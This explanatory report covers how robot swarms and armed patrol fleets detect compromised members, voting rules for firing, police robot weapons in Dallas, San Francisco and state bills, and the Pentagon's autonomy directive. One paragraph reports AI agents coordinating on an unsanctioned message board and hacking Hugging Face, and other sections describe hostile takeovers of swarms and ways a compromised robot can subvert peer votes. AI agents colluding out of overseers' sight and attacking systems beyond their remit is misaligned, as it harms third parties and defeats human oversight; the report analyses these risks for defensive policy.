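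| Clean up an infiltrated swarm | 4 of 12 | Three per removal, each hostile with probability 50% | More honest robots removed | Fewer honest robots removed; smart attackers caught more often |
| Resist a takeover | None | Two per removal and others at set times, all hostile | Hostile share reached 100% | Hostile share reached 80%, then fell below 33% |
| Grow while under attack | None | Two per removal and others at set times, each hostile with probability 50% | More hostile robots remained | Smart attackers fell almost to zero; the swarm almost doubled |

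The takeover experiment shows most clearly why the waiting period matters. With α = 1, hostile newcomers soon voted honest founders out. Only the founders could add blocks to the shared record, and each had to wait for several more blocks before adding another. Once too few founders remained, the record could stall, and without new blocks the swarm could not expel anyone. With α = 10, newcomers waited long enough for a vote that the founders could remove most of them first.

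The share of hostile robots finally fell below 33 percent under favourable conditions. The researchers added no more hostile robots in the last 15 minutes of each run, to measure detection alone. An attacker who kept sending robots might keep the share higher. The researchers also limited how quickly newcomers arrived, and the defence against Sybil attacks depends on that limit. A real open swarm would need some way to enforce it.

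Robots voted out honest peers in all three experiments, though less often with α = 10. Zakir and colleagues chart the rates but do not give percentages in the text. The mistakes had two main causes. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot that had spent its time in a white corner reported an unusually high value and looked faulty. Honest estimates also became more alike as the swarm approached the right answer, so the test for collusion could wrongly flag them. A depot's patrol robots would often agree without colluding too, because they have the same cameras and orders.

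The swarm expelled more honest robots in the growth experiment, even with α = 10, than in the clean-up. The estimates varied more as the swarm nearly tripled and then shrank, and more honest robots looked suspicious. The researchers describe the swarm as functioning properly if its estimate stays accurate and the number of hostile robots stays acceptable. Expelling an honest robot does not count against either measure if others can do its work.

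A waiting period restrains newcomers, but founders can vote from the start. In the clean-up experiment, the four hostile founders could vote throughout, whatever the value of α. When the attackers were smart, hostile robots continued to make up about a third of the swarm. A depot's fleet would consist almost entirely of founders, so α would do little against a worm that infected some of them. A patient attacker could also give ten honest estimates before voting against its peers. The researchers suggest judging a robot on its whole history, but this only helps against robots that have misbehaved before.

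The team also ran the takeover experiment on real robots, once for each combination of α and type of attacker. Each run began with eight robots in a one-square-metre arena and allowed no more than 24. The numbers of robots fell much as they did in matching simulations. This shows that the procedure can work on physical machines, but one run per setting is too few to estimate how often it fails.

The slow removal process would be a problem for armed robots. The vote stays open for five blocks, which takes at least 75 seconds at the target rate of one block every 15 seconds, and often longer when robots are out of contact. If the next routine check is eight minutes away, a hostile robot can do a great deal of damage before anyone proposes to remove it.

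### A vote to fire

A fleet could also vote on whether to shoot. If five patrol robots guard the depot and none may fire unless three vote for it, an attacker who controls one or two of them cannot force a shot. Without the vote, any compromised robot could fire by itself.

If each of five robots is independently compromised with probability p, the chance that hostile robots control the vote is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. With p = 0.05, this is about 0.0012, or one in 860. If instead a single flaw compromises all five together with probability 0.05, the chance rises to 0.05, and the vote gives no more protection than a single robot would.

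Requiring more votes makes it harder to force a shot but easier to prevent one. The table assumes p = 0.05, and the last column applies if one flaw affects all five.

| Votes needed to fire | Attacker can force a shot, robots compromised independently | Attacker can block a shot, robots compromised independently | Attacker can do either, all five compromised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 5% |
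| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 5% |

Stricter voting does not protect against a common-cause fault, and even a small chance of one can outweigh the risk from independent failures. If a shared flaw has a 1 percent chance of compromising the fleet, on top of the independent risk, the chance that an attacker can force a shot under the three-vote rule rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent.

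*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes how AI agents made by OpenAI coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. These were software agents, not robots, but the incident is evidence that units of similar design can misbehave together, so multiplying their separate chances of failure can underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

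Mixing designs would help more than adding votes. Suppose that two of the five robots run one maker's software, two run another's and the fifth runs a third, and that each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw that compromises every robot using it. To control three votes, an attacker then needs flaws in at least two designs. The probability of that is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent if all five robots shared one design. The advantage shrinks if all three makers use the same wireless module or software library. Robots from different makers also have more trouble interpreting one another's messages.

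The vote count itself can be wrong. With unsigned messages, five robots can tolerate only one Byzantine member; tolerating two would take seven robots. Suppose two honest robots mistakenly vote to fire on a peer and two vote against. A hostile fifth robot tells one of the mistaken robots "yes" and everyone else "no". The robot that heard "yes" counts three votes and fires, while the others count two and hold. Signed votes would expose the contradiction, but unless the robots compare them before anyone shoots, the signatures serve only to identify the culprit afterwards.

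Honest voters that share recognition software, such as identical drones, can also all make the same mistake. Remote attestation would not reveal the mistake, because the software would be approved.

### Shooting a peer instead of ignoring it

Excluding an honest robot did little harm in the laboratory swarms because a robot on the blocklist kept moving and relaying messages, and a human could later put it back. If the robots instead shot every robot on the blocklist, they would destroy two honest robots along with the two hostile ones in the seven-robot example. In the large simulation, shooting all 100 attackers this way would also destroy 100 of the 200 honest robots.

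Evidence that justifies ignoring a robot may not justify shooting it. When one robot accuses another and nothing else is known, each has roughly an even chance of being the hostile one. If ignoring an honest peer does a tenth of the harm of trusting a hostile one, then by the earlier rule for comparing the two errors, a robot should ignore any peer that is more than about 9 percent likely to be hostile. Other robots should therefore ignore both the accuser and the accused, but they should not shoot either one if the firing threshold is 80 percent, as in the earlier examples.

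Wrongful removals also weaken the group's ability to make later decisions. With unsigned messages, a group with f hostile members needs at least 3f + 1 robots to guarantee that the honest ones agree, so a group of ten can tolerate three hostile members. If the group destroys one honest robot by mistake, nine remain, three of them hostile, and agreement is no longer guaranteed. Expelling an honest robot from the voting has the same effect, but its peers can readmit it when they discover the mistake.

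False accusations also do more damage if a swarm shoots suspects instead of only ignoring them. The swarm could then lose more than a few reports, because a single compromised robot may be able to make honest robots destroy one another without firing its own gun. Under the rule that blocks both accuser and accused, the attacker would lose one robot for each one it eliminated, but might accept that exchange if it had hijacked its robot rather than bought it.

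A robot that was out of range during the vote sees one peer fire on another and has good reason to think the shooter is hostile. If it accuses or attacks the shooter, one expulsion can lead to several more. To prevent this, the robots would have to send the result to every robot nearby before firing, which is hardest when communication links are changing or an enemy is jamming them.

The argument for allowing force is nevertheless strong. Ignoring a robot's messages is enough when false messages are the only harm it can do, but an armed robot can still shoot after its peers have stopped listening to it. If it is about to fire on people, a 75-second vote will end too late. A robot that can see the attack could be allowed to use force to stop it without waiting for a vote or determining whether its peer is faulty, infected or following a bad order. It would still have to distinguish an attack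 from a defensive turn towards an unknown contact.

When no attack is under way, the fleet can use reversible measures. Its members can keep out of the suspect's line of fire, refuse its requests and call an operator. They could also obstruct it physically, though this is more dangerous if the suspect is armed. Wardega and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal in which robots on patrol surround a misbehaving member and impede its movement.

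The vote could also lock the suspect's weapon. The separate computer that controls the trigger would accept a lock order carrying three valid signatures, and only an operator could release the lock. A mistaken vote would disarm an uncompromised robot until someone had checked it. But an attacker who controlled three votes could disarm the other two robots, and an attacker who had also compromised the trigger computer could ignore the order.

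Zakir and colleagues propose that people set the rules for such votes in advance, including the conditions for an emergency pause and the kinds of action that also need a human signature. Shooting a peer would be an obvious candidate for this requirement. At the depot gate, with the control room out of contact, nobody could sign, so the robots could lock a suspect's gun or move away from the suspect but could not vote to destroy it.

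## Weapons on police and security robots

Whether police robots should carry weapons became a practical question in the United States in 2016, when Dallas police used a robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman. People controlled that robot and the ones San Francisco debated in 2022, and neither city expected its robots to identify one another. Public debate has mostly been about police violence, but robots' difficulty identifying one another is another reason to keep weapons off those that patrol together, since robots without guns do not need to vote on when to fire.

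### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a demonstration in Dallas. He also wounded nine officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). The Dallas Observer reported that Johnson then held off the police for more than four hours from the end of a hallway in a community college. When telephone negotiations failed, Police Chief David Brown sent in a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C4, a plastic explosive. Officers detonated the C4 near Johnson and killed him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes the Dallas police as the first to kill a suspect with a robot.

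Brown told CNN that his officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in the department's 12 pages of training material that it had considered arming the robot before. The robot was probably an Andros Mark V-A1, the model MuckRock names. Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, names a different model, but MuckRock was working from the department's own papers.

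Members of the police team later said they had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone, according to a Dallas Morning News report relayed by iNFOnews. If he believed them, he knew whose robot it was but was wrong about what it would do. Another robot watching the hallway could also have misjudged what it would do if its software listed bomb-disposal robots as unarmed. Fleet software therefore cannot safely classify a robot as harmless just because its model ships without a weapon.

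A grand jury declined in January 2018 to charge the officers. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts remained secret, so outsiders cannot judge how good the alternatives were. After the killing, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) conceded that lethal force by a remotely controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations. It added that the legal test is generally whether the threat was imminent and the force was a reasonable last resort, whatever the weapon.

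The officers in Dallas had fought and negotiated with Johnson for hours, and no account mentions another robot in the building, so identification was not the difficulty.

### San Francisco, November and December 2022

San Francisco tried to write a rule for such cases in advance. California's AB 481 requires police forces to report their military-style equipment every year and get local approval for the rules on its use. Mission Local reported that San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them fully functional, and had never used one to attack anyone.

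The department's first draft did not mention lethal force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee that reviewed it, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police crossed it out and instead allowed robots "as a deadly force option" only "when risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers" was imminent and outweighed any other available force. Government Fleet quotes a later version with a stricter second condition, that "officers cannot subdue the threat after using alternative force options or de-escalation tactics".

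San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott called lethal robots a last resort at a time when mass violence was becoming more common. The department had no plans to fit robots with firearms. It wanted to be able to send a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building and disorient or incapacitate an armed person inside, and it acknowledged that the charge could kill. Only the chief and two senior officers could authorise this. According to The Robot Report, the mayor's office argued that police should be able to use technology that can end violence and save lives.

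The published wording was broader than this plan because it limited when robots could kill but not which weapons they could carry. The department also owned several disruptors, which fit on a robot and use a blank shotgun shell to fire water at a bomb. Police in neighbouring Oakland had acknowledged they could load the same device with live rounds in an emergency. The Oakland police dropped their own proposal for lethal robots in October 2022 but hoped to return to it.

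Opponents expected police to use such robots more often than the policy intended. *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (Stanley, 2022), written for the ACLU, argued that force is overused when the operator faces no risk, and that links to the robot may degrade or be hacked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that police have a history of misusing equipment and that courts often under-enforce the standard of imminent danger. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee told Mission Local that hurting someone through a video screen is very different from hurting someone in front of you.

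On 6 December the board reversed itself, barred the police from using robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee. Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine (2022). The policy had needed a second vote before taking effect, so the police apparently never had this power. Scott had called the first vote a sign of overwhelming public support, and Stanley inferred from the protests that the public agreed with the ACLU, but neither a vote of 11 politicians nor a crowd of protesters is a good measure of public opinion.

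### Sentry guns that rely on a forbidden area

A fixed gun can avoid much of the identification problem if it covers an area that nobody on its own side should enter. The journalist Mark Anderson reported in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (2010) that automatic guns had completed a trial in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Colin Allen, a cognitive scientist, told him that the guns "can target and fire without human decision". Allen's statement describes what the guns could do in 2010. It does not show that South Korea let them fire without a human decision, or that they work this way today.

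Allen thought the guns differed from the killer robots of science fiction because they could not move and "everybody knows where not to go". He added that the guns could not distinguish a child from an adult.

Such a zone works by making the share of friends in the earlier formula for silent contacts very small. If one contact in 1,000 is a friend, a gun that fires at every contact without identifying any of them hits one friend for every 999 others. But if a repair crew works in the zone for a week and makes up half of the contacts, half of the gun's targets are friends. A person or system has to switch the gun off before the crew enters, and therefore has to know who the crew are.

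A no-entry zone around a gun protects only those who can tell where it is, so it does not protect a lost child or a robot whose navigation is off by 200 metres. The problem is worse when the guns move, because two patrol robots that each forbid entry within 80 metres will enter each other's zones whenever they pass at a gate.

A zone does not protect people outside it from a malfunction, either. Mark Anderson writes that in October 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa fired shells at nearby soldiers during an exercise and killed nine. A mechanical stop that limits how far a barrel can turn would protect people outside the barrel's arc even if the software failed, but not on a robot that can turn its whole body.

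### The makers' pledge of October 2022

Two months before San Francisco's reversal, six robot makers promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The letter followed viral videos of guns mounted on commercial robots, including some made by the signatories. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints it in full. Unitree's robots later turned out to have security flaws that could let malware spread from one robot to another.

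The companies pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support others who did. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They excluded existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The companies therefore did not oppose armed military robots in general, and their letter leaves room for disagreement about armed police robots.

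The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking it. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had already built a robot with a rifle for military buyers, according to Stanley. A pledge also cannot stop an owner from attaching a weapon after the sale.

Boston Dynamics goes further in its terms of sale, which forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. Stanley reports that the company says it will revoke the licence of a customer who arms one. The company can therefore penalise buyers it can identify, though it may learn of a violation only after someone gets hurt. Boston Dynamics says its commitment alone is not enough and wants laws against misuse.

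The companies have a commercial reason to want such laws, since they warn in their letter that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. Their concern about safety may still be sincere, but their support is weak evidence that a ban would cost the industry nothing, because they would keep selling unarmed robots while other companies would lose the market for armed ones.

### State laws and bills in 2026

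California's legislature passed AB 2681 in 2024 with no "no" votes, according to ACLU California Action (2024). The bill would have made it an offence to build, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot with a weapon. CalMatters' *AB 2681* lists fines of $100 to $2,000 and exemptions for the US Department of Defense and its contractors, among others.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2681 on 22 September 2024. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), he supported the bill's aim but objected that it would prevent police from using remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects into the open with less-lethal force. DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024) reported that the bill's author, Akilah Weber, felt "blindsided" by late opposition and planned to try again.

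The proposal that got furthest in 2026 was the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*. It covers any device that moves at a distance from its operator "based on commands or in response to sensor data", so it treats remotely controlled and autonomous robots alike. Its definition of a weapon includes firearms, explosives, weaponised lasers, chemical irritants and kinetic projectiles. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person.

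The bill would let police use armed robots only for bomb disposal, related training, and "the destruction of property" when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. News summaries make these exceptions sound broader. The Daily Hampshire Gazette, for example, reported that police could still use armed robots against "imminent threats". Police could probably use a robot to blow open a door, but killing a gunman directly, as in Dallas, does not fit the wording. Because a robot is property, the bill would apparently let a police robot shoot another robot that was about to kill someone.

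A private security company would have no such exception. Arming robots A and B would be a crime if they belonged to a commercial depot, but the ban would not apply if they belonged to a US military depot.

Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the Massachusetts House passed the bill 155 to 1. The Legislature's official page for the bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, still listed it with a Senate committee on 16 July 2026. GBH's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explains that only bills that both chambers had passed and were negotiating by 31 July would remain under consideration until the session ended. Mintz had suggested that legislators might add the robot rules to an economic development bill, which GBH listed as still active. Nobody has confirmed that they did, so the proposal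 should not be counted as law.

| Place | What the measure says about weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Police policy would have allowed lethal force by robot as a last resort | Reversed on 6 December 2022, before taking effect |
| Oakland | Police proposal would have allowed lethal force by robot | Police withdrew it in October 2022 |
| California | AB 2681 would have banned armed robots, including many police uses | Vetoed on 22 September 2024 |
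| Massachusetts | H.5444 would ban armed robots, with narrow police exceptions | Passed the House; Senate passage unconfirmed |

Mintz also mentions proposals in New York. In June, Guariglia (2026) warned for the EFF in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that the country lacked substantial regulation of the subject. In November he was still setting out what a ban should contain, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*. In 2016 the ACLU described a consensus among police and industry that domestic drones should not carry weapons, but an informal consensus does not bind police departments.

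### The argument from peer identification

The makers and the ACLU want to limit weapons because of misuse, overuse and lost public trust. The swarm researchers studied how to find hostile members of a group but did not discuss guns. Neither group considers weapons and hostile group members together, so the argument below is an inference from their separate findings.

1. A fleet cannot reliably tell a compromised robot from a sound one. An infected robot keeps its keys, and Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues showed that a hostile robot using only its own name escapes their radio test. The philosopher Peter Asaro told Mark Anderson that outsiders may be unable to distinguish a drone's accidental strike from an intentional one.
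2. A weapon makes a mistake about a peer hard or impossible to reverse. The laboratory swarms could readmit an honest robot after expelling it, but they could not have done so after destroying it.
3. Shooting a rogue robot safely requires the identification that step 1 says is missing. Better rules of engagement do not supply it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote software that checks whether a military robot may fire, but it assumes that the robot can already tell its targets apart.
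4. Removing the weapons limits the harm that a misidentified or compromised robot can do, even if nobody solves the identification problem. The makers' letter states part of this when it warns that weapons on widely available robots raise "new risks of harm".

A fleet should therefore not carry weapons routinely unless they prevent more harm than the mistakes would cause. This argument does not support a ban in every case, because holding fire can also have irreversible consequences when a rogue robot is about to shoot someone.

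Robots' inability to identify one another is also a matter of degree. Attestation and individual keys catch some compromised robots, so the case for disarming a fleet is weaker if it has good versions of both. The argument applies least to a single robot that officers arm for one emergency, like the one in Dallas, which had no armed peers to misidentify.

### Twenty robots and 190 pairs

Small error rates matter more in larger fleets because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of robots. Twenty robots form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair meets once an hour, the fleet has 4,560 meetings a day. If a robot mistakes its peer for an enemy in one of every 10,000 meetings, the fleet averages about 0.46 errors a day, or 166 a year. These rates are hypothetical, and no one has published a measured rate for armed patrol robots.

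Forty robots form 780 pairs, and the errors rise to about 1.9 a day. A fleet of 20 would have to misidentify peers no more than once in about 1.7 million meetings to limit errors to one a year.

Most errors might do no harm. If one error in 100 led to a shot, the fleet would fire on its own members about 1.7 times a year. A company that expects a serious armed attack once in ten years would then have about 17 mistaken shots for each attack that the guns might stop. Arming the robots could still be worthwhile if each mistaken shot destroyed only a machine and the attack threatened several lives, but stray bullets can also hit people.

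Like the average IFF reply rate, this average does not reflect the risk of many errors occurring at once. If a bad update makes every robot misidentify every peer, all 190 pairs could produce an error within an hour.

### Objections to removing the weapons

#### A person can approve each shot

Requiring a person to authorize a weapon's release can work very well when that person has time and independent information. In August 2007, a crew near Las Vegas was remotely flying an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and saw four men on a hilltop at 2 a.m. local time. No coalition soldiers had reported being there, so Colonel David Sullivan ordered the ten-minute launch sequence. He then noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never seen small Taliban units do. Commanders checked again with their troops, and Sullivan stopped the strike on the men, who were Americans,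 with minutes to spare.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute to decide and only the computer's own data to go on. A guard who sees a patrol robot's camera image is probably somewhere between these cases. The ACLU warns that remote operators lack the all-round awareness of someone on the scene and may direct force at the wrong target.

Frequent false requests would also affect the guard's judgement. If each of the 0.46 daily errors produced a request to fire and a real attacker appeared once a month, the guard would receive about 14 false requests for every real one. A guard who always refused would be right 93 percent of the time, but would also refuse the real requests.

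Human release protects A and B when they lose contact with the control room, because neither may fire without approval. A compromised robot could still fire if its main computer can operate the trigger.

#### Armed robots protect officers

The wish to keep officers out of an armed person's reach is hard to dismiss after five officers were killed in Dallas. Newsom's example of a barricaded suspect also shows that a broad ban can remove less dangerous options. Using a robot to release pepper spray may be better for everyone than sending in officers with rifles.

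A police robot can provide much of its protection without a weapon. An unarmed robot can look around a corner or carry a phone, and its operator can wait because no officer is in the line of fire. Arkin similarly argues that military robots, which have no inherent right to self-defence, can approach an unknown person less hastily than a soldier. The ACLU argues that operators' distance from the danger may also make force too easy to use. It expects even more overuse of less-lethal weapons because police see less at stake.

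The evidence does not show which effect is larger. In 2022, Stanley described the Dallas case as the only lethal use of a robot by American police, and a single case cannot show how often officers would use weapons if every robot carried them. It does suggest that the need was rare enough to meet without permanently arming a whole fleet. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law quoted in Stanford CIS's *Police robots*, could not imagine American society tolerating robots that routinely carried weapons.

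Less-lethal weapons can reduce the harm when robots misidentify each other. Pepper spray, for example, would hardly damage robot B, though it would still injure a person whom robot A had mistaken for an intruder.

#### Unarmed robots can injure people too

Robots can be dangerous even without weapons. The hacked Unitree humanoid rushed at a reporter, and a heavy patrol robot could crush someone. Stanley therefore wants to prohibit police robots from carrying weapons and from pushing or even nudging people.

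Removing the gun still reduces the danger by limiting the robot's reach. A robot moving at 2 metres a second takes 40 seconds to reach someone 80 metres away, while a bullet travelling at 800 metres a second takes a tenth of a second. In 40 seconds, the person can often go through a door or press a stop button. A person in a wheelchair or beside the robot may be unable to do either, so even unarmed robots need limits on speed and force.

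An unarmed robot may also be armed later. Dallas officers planned their bomb within 20 minutes, and Oakland's disruptor needed only a different shell to become a weapon. A rule that covers modification and possession, as the Massachusetts bill does, addresses this better than a manufacturer's promise.

#### Attackers may bring armed robots

Representative Michael Day, who introduced the Massachusetts bill on the House floor, cited two cases during the debate. He described a Tennessee man arrested in November 2024 while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to use one at a pride parade. A ban gives police a reason to arrest such people before they attack, but it will not stop everyone.

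Guards need some defence against these attackers, but their patrol robots do not necessarily need guns. Weapons used against drones have their own identification problem, as the laser crew near Fort Hancock found. Arming the robots also makes a takeover more dangerous. If a worm takes over 20 armed robots, the attacker gets 20 guns already inside the fence as well as the 20 moving cameras that unarmed robots would provide.

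### Four ways to limit the danger

A ban, human release, a physical lock and fixed zones each block a different step between a robot's mistake and a shot. A physical lock is one that the robot's main computer cannot open, such as a lock on the gun that a guard opens with a key. The table applies these four measures to the hypothetical fleet of 20 robots. The figures are based on the assumptions that a person rejects nine out of ten mistaken requests, that guards open the locks for one hour a month, and that robots in fixed zones meet only two neighbours each, which reduces the number of pairs that can meet from 190 to 20.

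| Measure | Mistakes a year that could lead to a shot | What a compromised robot can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166 | Fire at any time | None until something goes wrong |
| Ban on weapons | 0 | Ram people, spy, block a gate | No armed response by robot |
| Human release | 17 | Fire, if its main computer controls the trigger | No shots without a working link |
| Physical lock | 0.2 | Fire only while the lock is open | Delay in an emergency |
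| Fixed zones | 18 | Leave its zone, if its main computer controls the wheels | Robots cannot help one another freely |

The lock's yearly figure is low only if the guards open it at ordinary times, but they are most likely to open it during an attack. The robots may then converge on one place while smoke blocks their cameras and jamming blocks their replies. If they meet ten times as often during the hour of the attack and make ten times as many errors per meeting, the yearly figure rises from 0.2 to 23, which is higher than the figure for human release at ordinary times.

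A lock and human release work better together than alone. The lock keeps a hijacked computer from firing during the long periods when nobody needs the gun, and after a guard opens it, the person can still reject mistaken requests to fire. Both safeguards fail if an attacker deceives the person into opening the lock and approving fire, for example with a false alarm followed by a false camera image.

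Fixed zones work for guns that never move and for patrols whose routes don't have to overlap. They give little protection at a shared gate or charging station. A company could install a mechanical switch at the entrance to these places to lock each robot's weapon as it arrives. The switch would work even if the robot's software misjudged its position.

For most police and private security fleets, a ban on routine weapons seems the better choice, because the documented need is rare and armed human officers can respond instead. If a police force keeps an exception for emergencies, officers can store the weapon away from the robots and attach it only when they need it, as they did in Dallas. Officers there had time to do this because the standoff lasted more than four hours, but they probably could not attach a weapon in time to stop a two-minute attack.

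## Military rules for autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

A ban on armed police and security robots would not cover the armed forces, whose robots are more likely to face jamming and a capable enemy. Military policy and international law set the limits for those robots. The main US policy is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. In Geneva, governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an international instrument on the subject. The directive has no rule on how one armed robot must identify another, and neither does the body of law the Geneva talks build on, but parts of both apply when a robot fires on a peer by mistake.

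### What the Pentagon directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the American military designs, tests, buys and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. The drone boats that collided off California in 2025 were unarmed, so the directive did not apply to them.

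The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of one model are not. A patrol robot sent to fire on any tracked vehicle with a gun mount is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person wrote the description. Robot B at the depot gate would also fit that description.

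Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the situation. Nobody has to approve each shot. A commander who decides that armed robots should guard the depot, and who sets their firing rules, could meet the requirement even if asleep when A meets B.

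The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force on someone or something its commanders and operators did not mean to attack. This definition covers a shot at B, and it is the closest the directive comes to a rule on friendly fire. The directive does not mention friendly forces, require an IFF set or give a maximum error rate. Designers have to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and the directive adds that this does not mean never firing. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned similarly about friendly fire in 1993. The acceptable risk depends on the victim, though, since a commander might tolerate losing one robot a year to its own fleet but not one soldier.

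Weapons must also pass realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Such behavior could include two robots each treating the other's defensive move as a threat, but the directive does not specifically require testing robots in groups.

Rare mistakes are hard to find by testing. If peers meet n times without a mistaken identification, testers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 30,000 faultless meetings to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. The hypothetical fleet of 20 robots, with its 4,560 meetings a day, would complete these in a week. To show that the fleet makes no more than one error a year, testers would have to watch it for three years without seeing any. Simulation is much faster, and the directive encourages it for checking changes to software, but it leaves out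 problems such as mud on a camera lens unless programmers think to include them.

After a weapon enters service, every change to its software needs new tests to show that critical safety features still work. These tests could catch an update that corrupts every robot's key store if the testers count identification as a critical safety feature.

Larger changes need fresh approval from senior officials. The directive lists substantial differences in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, but not changes among the forces on the weapon's own side. If the depot buys a second model of patrol robot, A's software and mission stay the same, but A may have no data to recognise it. Officials could treat the new model as a change in A's surroundings, though the directive leaves that decision to them.

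### When the link fails

The 2023 directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and requires designers to make failures rarer and less harmful. It has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operators.

A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". With the radio link down, robot A cannot obtain input, so it has to stop when it reaches the edge of its area or its permitted time runs out. Within those limits it may still fire at B. A commander could make a working link one of the constraints, but then an enemy could stop both robots from firing by jamming the link.

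Area limits can keep robots apart if each robot has its own area. Suppose robots A and B have neighbouring areas, A fires only at contacts it locates inside its area, and each robot's estimate of its own position can be off by 200 metres. B could stray 200 metres outside its area without detecting the error, and A could misjudge B's position by another 200 metres. An empty strip 400 metres wide between the areas allows for both errors, although a stray bullet could still cross it. The directive does not require such a strip, or any coordination between the areas of different weapons.

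Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and their displays must give "transparent feedback on system status". If B's link to the control room works, its operator should learn that B's navigation has failed, but these provisions do not require B to send that information to A. The directive's rules on tampering and cybersecurity require designers to make B hard to hijack, but they do not address how A should treat B if someone hijacks it.

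### Defensive weapons that need no senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering. It needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets", a phrase broad enough to include peer robots.

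Four kinds of weapon need no such review. Materiel in the table means equipment rather than people.

| Exempt weapons | Conditions | Possible harm to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects each target or specific group | The operator selects a friend by mistake |
| Local defence of bases with personnel, and of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | An operator supervises; materiel targets only; the attack is time-critical or comes in overwhelming numbers | A friendly aircraft or drone looks like an incoming missile |
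| Defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises; materiel targets only | A friendly robot comes close to the one under protection |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers | Materiel targets only | A jammer disables a friendly drone |

The third exemption bears most directly on peers. The Pentagon can field A without senior review if an operator supervises it and its job is to defend other robots against machines. The exemption for crewed bases and ships covers only sudden or overwhelming attacks, but this one has no such limit. The drafters presumably accepted lighter scrutiny because a mistake should destroy only equipment. Friendly robots are also equipment, so the exemption applies where a peer is most likely to be the victim. A would still need the ordinary tests and a legal review.

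A supervised weapon is designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive has no rule for classifying such a weapon once jamming has cut off its operators. An American weapon with no receiver, like some Russian V2Us, could not qualify as supervised and would need the review.

The exemptions also depend on what a weapon is intended to attack, which may differ from what it hits. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that they believed was a missile.

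The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review if the military need is urgent. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### Whether the 2023 version still applies

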